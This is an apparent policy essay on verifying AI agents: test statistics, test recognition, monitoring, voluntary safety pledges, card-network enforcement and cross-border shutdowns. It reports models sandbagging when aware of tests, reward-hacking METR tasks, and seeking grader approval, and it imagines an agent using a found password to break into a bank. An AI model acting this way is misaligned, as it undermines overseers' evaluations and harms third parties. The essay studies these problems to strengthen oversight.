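OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Developers still decide whether to grant this kind of access, and they can define it narrowly.

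### What 30,000 clean tests prove

Statistics limit what an assessor can conclude from tests, however much it can see. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

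After 30,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. For an agent that takes a million actions a day, the tests can't rule out about 100 failures a day, though the true number might be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 3 million clean trials.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use, that neither the agent nor its surroundings change afterwards, and that the assessor notices every failure. Small departures from these assumptions can matter a great deal.

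For instance, the 30,000 trials might consist of 300 refund disputes that the assessor ran 100 times each. If the agent always handles a given dispute the same way, the repeats add no information, so the assessor effectively has 300 trials and a bound of 1%, which allows 10,000 failures a day. If the assessor also notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 2%.

Failures that are too rare to appear in a test can still affect many people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds safely in a small trial but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. The paper estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than only counting failures, and uses the largest probabilities to forecast how the model will behave across far more queries.

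Assessors can learn more from the same number of tests by estimating each query's probability of producing a dangerous answer. Suppose one of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 500 chance of producing one. Running each query once would probably reveal nothing, but estimating that query's probability would reveal the risk. Forecasting the risk in deployment still depends on the test queries resembling those that real users will send.

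### Twenty steps at 99% each

An agent's task usually takes many steps, so a small error rate at each step can produce a much larger one for the whole task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, all of them will succeed 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

The 82% figure is the chance of completing the task only if the steps fail independently, each is equally reliable, and any single failure ruins the task. An agent that notices a rejected payment and tries again will do better, while one that reads the wrong order number at step two may do worse, since every later step uses that number. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that early errors in long plans compound over every later step.

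They also distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. A developer can truthfully advertise that its agent completed a difficult 20-step purchase, but a buyer needs to know how many attempts that took. The buyer should ask for results on whole tasks as well as individual steps.

### When the test differs from the job

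Even a large test may not represent an agent's work. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour. Deployers make much larger changes. The retailer might connect the agent to a new payment system whose error messages it misreads, or let it take instructions from another company's agent. Even perfect tests of the old tools might not reveal the failures these changes cause.

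Developers try to make tests more realistic by using past activity. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI replays roughly 1.3 million past conversations to predict how a model will behave after release. If a replay found no failures and met the same assumptions, the bound would be about 1 in 430,000 conversations. Replays work less well for agents, because the new model may issue a command that the old one didn't. The record then contains no response, and the tester has to invent one.

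Some models can also detect when they are being tested. An invented company with three employees, or a password left conspicuously in an empty folder, may be enough of a clue. In some experiments, models deliberately scored lower when a high score would have made the developer less likely to deploy them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses how test recognition limits what fixed sets of tests can establish.

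Test results can be much weaker evidence if the agent recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean trials are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The assessor doesn't know the percentage, and if the agent recognises every test, the results place no bound on its behaviour elsewhere. Recognising tests can also make an agent look worse than it is, because it may attack a system it believes is simulated but leave a real one alone.

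A model may please its grader without recognising a particular test. Højmark and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader wanted.

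The experiment used one run and beliefs the researchers had planted in the model, so it doesn't establish how a released product behaves. But it is a serious warning for assessors, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders may do well in any test whose purpose it can guess. Comparing versions of the model exposed the trend, which is a good argument for METR's request to see earlier ones.

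Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks people who talk of "auditing" such claims assume a more mature science than exists.

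### One success proves more than 100 failures

Tests can show that an agent has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If an agent breaks into a well-secured test server once, it can break into at least some such servers. If it fails 100 times, it may lack the ability, but the assessor may also have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or the agent may be failing on purpose.

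An assessor can strengthen a negative result by trying hard to overturn it. It might pay experts to improve the agent's tools, give the agent many more attempts and train the model further on similar tasks. If none of this changes the result, the conclusion is still limited to the methods the assessor tried, and somebody could release a better harness the following month.

Even apparent successes need checking. *The perilous state of frontier AI* describes a METR evaluation in which a model repeatedly found ways to score well without completing the tasks. METR measures models by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. Estimates for this model ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the false successes, and METR dismissed the distribution as meaningless. An assessor who saw only the scores would have had no reason to dismiss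 it.

The problem is growing as models improve. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Assessors should be wary of treating a low score as a safety guarantee, because a test may miss a dangerous ability that the agent has.

### Can continuous monitoring fill the gap?

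Many assessors now want to watch agents at work instead of examining them once before release. Apollo points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

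Monitoring can also catch rare failures that tests before release miss. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 actions, and a monitor catches half of its failures. If the agent takes a million actions on its first day, the monitor would flag about 50 failures. The same agent would have about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests before release without a single failure. Monitoring real work also removes the need to invent realistic tasks, although an agent may still behave differently if it knows that someone is watching.

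METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing each model at its public release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The assessment would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models.

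Brundage and colleagues prefer to examine slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals, review major changes when they happen, and use software to monitor settings that can change daily. This would cost less than having experts recheck everything each week, and findings would have an end date, as with the retailer's certificate.

Monitoring can't replace tests before release, because it detects most failures after they have happened. Late detection may be acceptable for a wrongful refusal, which the retailer can reverse with an apology, but not for an agent that deletes a hospital's records. The monitor may also miss the failure, as the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest, so someone has to test the monitor too. A sensible order is to test the agent in isolation, release it with narrow permissions, and widen them only as evidence from real use accumulates.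 Companies also need joint tests to find failures that arise when their agents interact.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers and deployers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of its training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A rival could save months by learning which training method failed. Deployers hold customers' messages and addresses, which those customers never agreed to show an auditor.

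Each assessor that holds a copy of this information is another place it could be stolen from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

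Assessors may not need to take information out of the company. GovAI argues that working inside the company can give them deeper access under stronger security controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If information is too sensitive to share at all, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditor, who would then have to check that system, perhaps with planted errors.

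When the assessor works on the company's equipment, the company may be able to see which files the assessor opens and prepare its answers. The assessor should therefore be able to keep some tests secret, run them on its own software and choose records at random.

Redactions are harder to settle because the public can't judge whether a company is hiding a trade secret or something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a summary to the public. An independent referee could also decide disputed redactions. Since AI secrets quickly become less useful to rivals, a developer could agree to release most of the redacted evidence after a year, when it could still help people improve assessments.

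Wide access is expensive. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, processing 481 million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $4.8 million, not including the cost of investigating suspicious cases. That may be reasonable for a frontier developer whose models run inside thousands of companies, but most deployers could not afford it.

The boot retailer's agent needs a much smaller assessment. An assessor could take 1,500 refusals at random from the log, hide the customers' names and compare each refusal with the returns policy and delivery record. If all 1,500 were correct, the assessor could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.2% of the agent's refusals were wrong during that period. At five minutes per refusal, this would take one person 125 hours. The assessor would also need to check that the log was complete, for example by comparing it with complaints sent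 to the card network.

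## Do these institutions need the force of law, and can they work across borders?

An assessor can examine only the companies that agree to it, unless someone can require the others to take part. Supporters of voluntary schemes expect customers, insurers and business partners to put enough pressure on companies to participate, while critics expect the companies that most need checking to refuse.

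Suppose 100 retailers run refund agents. Eighty are careful, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. The other twenty are careless, and each has a 20% chance. All 100 together can expect 4.8 serious failures a year. If 60 of the careful retailers and none of the careless ones join a voluntary scheme, the scheme covers 60% of the retailers but only an eighth of the expected failures.

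Supporters can reply that staying out would look suspicious. The 40 retailers outside the scheme now have an average failure rate of 10.5%, so a well-informed business partner would avoid them. The remaining careful retailers would then join to avoid being associated with the others, and everyone could see who was left. This works only if people notice that a retailer has no certificate and can easily go elsewhere, which is probably not true of a shopper looking for a particular pair of boots.

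### The record of voluntary pledges

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored every company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

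The sixteen companies averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Only two of the sixteen had arranged to share non-public information with the government.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company that kept a promise privately got no credit. That probably explains some of the 17% average for protecting model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), since publishing security measures can help thieves. Other scores are too generous, such as the full marks for labelling audio and images that went to companies that made neither. The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments, and the study can't show what the companies would have done without them.

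At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A policy that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but some of the policies' wording would be a problem under any standard, because an auditor has nothing to verify when a company says that it "may consider" a pause.

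The policies also change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share falls to about half if new commitments count as changes. Where companies had published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes and did not describe 30% even vaguely. Zhu relied on AI models for much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But an auditor who reads only the latest version could hold a company to a weaker promise without knowing that a stronger one had existed.

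### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). On 24 February 2026 it replaced that promise with a more flexible policy. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The new policy sets out recommendations for the whole industry separately and provides for risk reports with outside review (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

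Zhu counted 86 material changes in this revision. Fifty-six weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and four strengthened one. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promises, but didn't mention some changes, such as dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes voluntary commitments more broadly, arguing that when one developer weakens its standards, its competitors have a reason to follow.

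Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it is also a good reason not to rely on pledges when keeping them would put a developer at a disadvantage. A developer can publish a risk report whatever its rivals do, but stopping work for six months is much harder if they carry on, so a promise to stop probably needs a rule that binds all of them. The White House accord mostly contains promises that are easier to keep, such as hiring an auditor.

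### How card networks bind a boot shop

Some private companies can compel others without a statute because those others can't do without their services. Browser makers have this power over certificate issuers, and card networks have it over merchants.

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council in 2006 to maintain a common security standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card data. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while small ones usually fill in a questionnaire. The boot retailer's contract is with the bank that processes its card payments, not with Visa, but the bank's own agreement requires the bank to follow Visa's rules. If the retailer breaks the standard, Visa can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the retailer. The bank can ultimately stop the retailer from taking cards, and few retailers would survive that.

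These contracts work across borders without a treaty, because shops in Brazil and Barbados both need to take cards. But compliance is lower than the threat would suggest. Verizon, which sells assessments under the standard, reported that 55% of the organisations it checked were still fully compliant between annual assessments in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million of its customers' cards.

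It is hard to say how many thefts the standard has prevented, because it applies to almost every business that takes cards, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

Card networks have also changed behaviour by changing who pays for fraud. From October 2015, American losses from counterfeit cards generally fell on the merchant or card issuer that had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by the end of 2018, counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at merchants that had upgraded. Some fraud moved online, where the chip doesn't help. A network could similarly make merchants bear the loss if they accept an agent's payment without checking the agent's authority.

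A card network protects itself first, though, and has little reason to care about harm that costs it nothing. Merchants also have limited say in its rules. Legislators can make a private standard legally binding if they think it is good enough. In 2009, for example, Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download it, put a harness around it and run it as an agent. The developer can't see what the agent does, update it or switch it off.

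Developers who signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that France launched on 9 November 2026, promised ways to shut down models "within their control", but they don't control downloaded copies. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also acknowledges the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't say what anyone must do about it.

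Rules on developers can still require tests before the weights are released. After release, duties would have to fall on someone closer to the agent.

| Duty falls on | What they could do | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Limit the agent's permissions, keep logs and report incidents | People who ignore the law |
| Hosting company | Check who rents a server and suspend it after a complaint | Agents on the owner's own computer |
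| Payment service | Identify the payer and decline payments | Harm that involves no payment |
| Site that distributes models | Warn users or remove a dangerous version | Copies that people have already downloaded |

A duty on deployers would work well for the boot retailer. If it ran its refund agent on a downloaded model, it would still have an address, a bank account and customers who could complain. Verification would be easier in one respect, because a downloaded file stays the same until the retailer replaces it, whereas a supplier can update a model it hosts. An assessor could record the file's cryptographic fingerprint and later check whether the retailer was still using the tested model.

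Hosting companies could catch some criminals, because the largest open models need expensive hardware that many people rent. But a smaller model can run on a laptop, and a hosting company can't easily tell what its customers' software is doing without intruding on their privacy. When criminals run an agent on their own machine, the remaining protections are the victim's security and the police. Laws that add heavy costs only for hosted models could also push ordinary businesses towards downloadable ones, which is another reason to base legal duties on what an agent does rather than on who trained its model.

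### An agent in one country, its victim in another

Suppose a company in Brazil rents a server in the Netherlands to run a purchasing agent. While looking for a supplier's payment details, the agent finds a password, enters a bank's system in Barbados and disrupts its payments.

The bank can disconnect its own system, and Barbados can order local networks to block traffic from the server. A Barbadian court could also order the Brazilian company to stop, but if the company has no property or staff in Barbados, it may ignore the order. Brazil has direct power over the company, and the Netherlands has direct power over the hosting company, but both would first have to learn about the harm and find a legal basis for acting. If the model came from an American developer and the agent was using a hosted model, the developer might be able to cut off the agent fastest.

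At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, addressed a similar case. She agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). She wants this to be a condition of sale. Such a condition could stop agents that Barbados had bought, but not the agent in the Netherlands, because nobody in Barbados bought it.

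Existing arrangements for cybercrime help more with gathering evidence than with stopping an attack. More than 70 countries belong to the Budapest Convention, a treaty that requires each to keep a contact point available around the clock. A member can ask another to preserve computer records quickly, but it can't use the treaty to order the shutdown of a server in another country. Formal requests for the records themselves often take months.

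Just Security argues that governments should build on existing international rules that are not specific to AI. This makes sense for investigations and compensation, which don't have to finish within the hour, but emergency stops need a faster process. Hosting companies could agree to suspend a server for 24 hours when a designated authority in any participating country presented evidence of an attack. A local court would have to approve any longer suspension. To discourage false requests, the authority should have to pay for the damage if it had no reasonable grounds for the request.

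Another working paper called *Governing AI Agents*, by Amlan Mohanty of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists cross-border disputes among five contested, unresolved issues. His proposed remedies combine voluntary commitments, independent verification and coordination between governments.

### Whose certificate counts?

Borders also complicate ordinary business. If the Brazilian agent asks the Barbadian bank to open an account and presents a certificate from a Brazilian assessor, the bank has to decide whether to rely on that certificate.

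Under mutual recognition, Barbados would accept the Brazilian certificate as if its own assessor had issued it. The company would pay for one assessment instead of one in every country. Twenty countries would need 190 agreements to recognise one another in pairs, so a single joint agreement would be much simpler. About 30 countries already have a joint agreement, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, for security certificates on information technology products. In 2014 they narrowed it, and they no longer automatically recognise most certificates for higher levels of assurance.

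A company could choose the most lenient country, much as it might choose a lenient assessor, so countries need a way to withdraw recognition. Aviation authorities rely heavily on the country that first certified an aircraft, but after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the model before the United States did.

Common standards require less trust, because countries agree on how to run and report a test but each decides which results to accept. Such standards are the main promise of the Paris Call. Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to share information about serious incidents. But developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room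 to refuse.

Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, including the UK, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By 23 November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. It sets no common limits on risk. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, China is also developing its own security requirements and testing facilities for agents. The bank in Barbados could therefore receive American and Chinese test results that it cannot compare.

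Macron wants countries to make acceptance of the declaration's principles a condition of access to their markets. This would give a voluntary text some of the force of law, because losing access to a market as large as Europe would be very costly for a developer. A developer might ignore conditions set by a small country such as Barbados, but small countries could get more leverage by setting conditions together.

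At the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that lack expertise. He also wants countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses. A UN process would give a voice to countries that usually have none, and allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first AI governance dialogue in July had never taken part in such a discussion. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and a framework that the United States or China rejected would miss many of the leading developers.

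Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for a decentralised network of institutions rather than a single centre. If one forum stalls, others can continue, and governments can use whichever works best for a particular task. This approach fits current politics better than waiting for a treaty. But the victim of a fast-moving attack may not know which institution to call, and each institution may assume that another is dealing with it.

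The three approaches can also support one another. Countries could begin by recognising certificates for narrow claims that anyone can recheck, such as which company is responsible for an agent. They would need common tests before recognising claims about an agent's behaviour. An international body could then check the national schemes, as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of aviation without certifying aircraft itself. The body's task would be feasible because it would audit a few dozen national authorities rather than inspect millions of deployers.

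### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The figures so far don't show whether more companies take part when the law requires it. Twelve of the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments (60%) had published a safety policy by the end of 2025. Less than 5% of employers had published an audit under New York City's law requiring audits of hiring tools. But the Seoul figure excludes companies that never signed, and the New York figure includes employers that may have been exempt.

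A fair comparison would count every company that runs similar agents, including those outside the scheme. It would also weight each company by how active its agents are or how much harm they cause, because a scheme can cover most companies and still miss most of the failures. Careful companies are more likely to volunteer, so researchers would need to check whether participating companies had better outcomes for some reason other than the scheme.

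A card network could test whether a mandate reduces disputes by requiring certificates only from merchants whose agents handle more than a million purchases a year. Researchers could then compare disputed purchases at merchants just above and below that threshold, which should otherwise be similar. If the merchants above it had fewer disputes after the rule began, and there was no such gap before, the requirement would explain much of the difference. If certificates became common but disputes didn't fall, the standard would need to be improved before any legislature copied it.

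Governments could use drills to test how well they can stop agents hosted in other countries. An authority in Barbados could ask a Dutch hosting company to suspend a harmless test agent, without warning the staff who handle such requests, and record how long it took. Repeating this with different countries and hosts, and adding some forged requests, would show how often hosts act on a genuine request within an hour and how often they act on a forged one.
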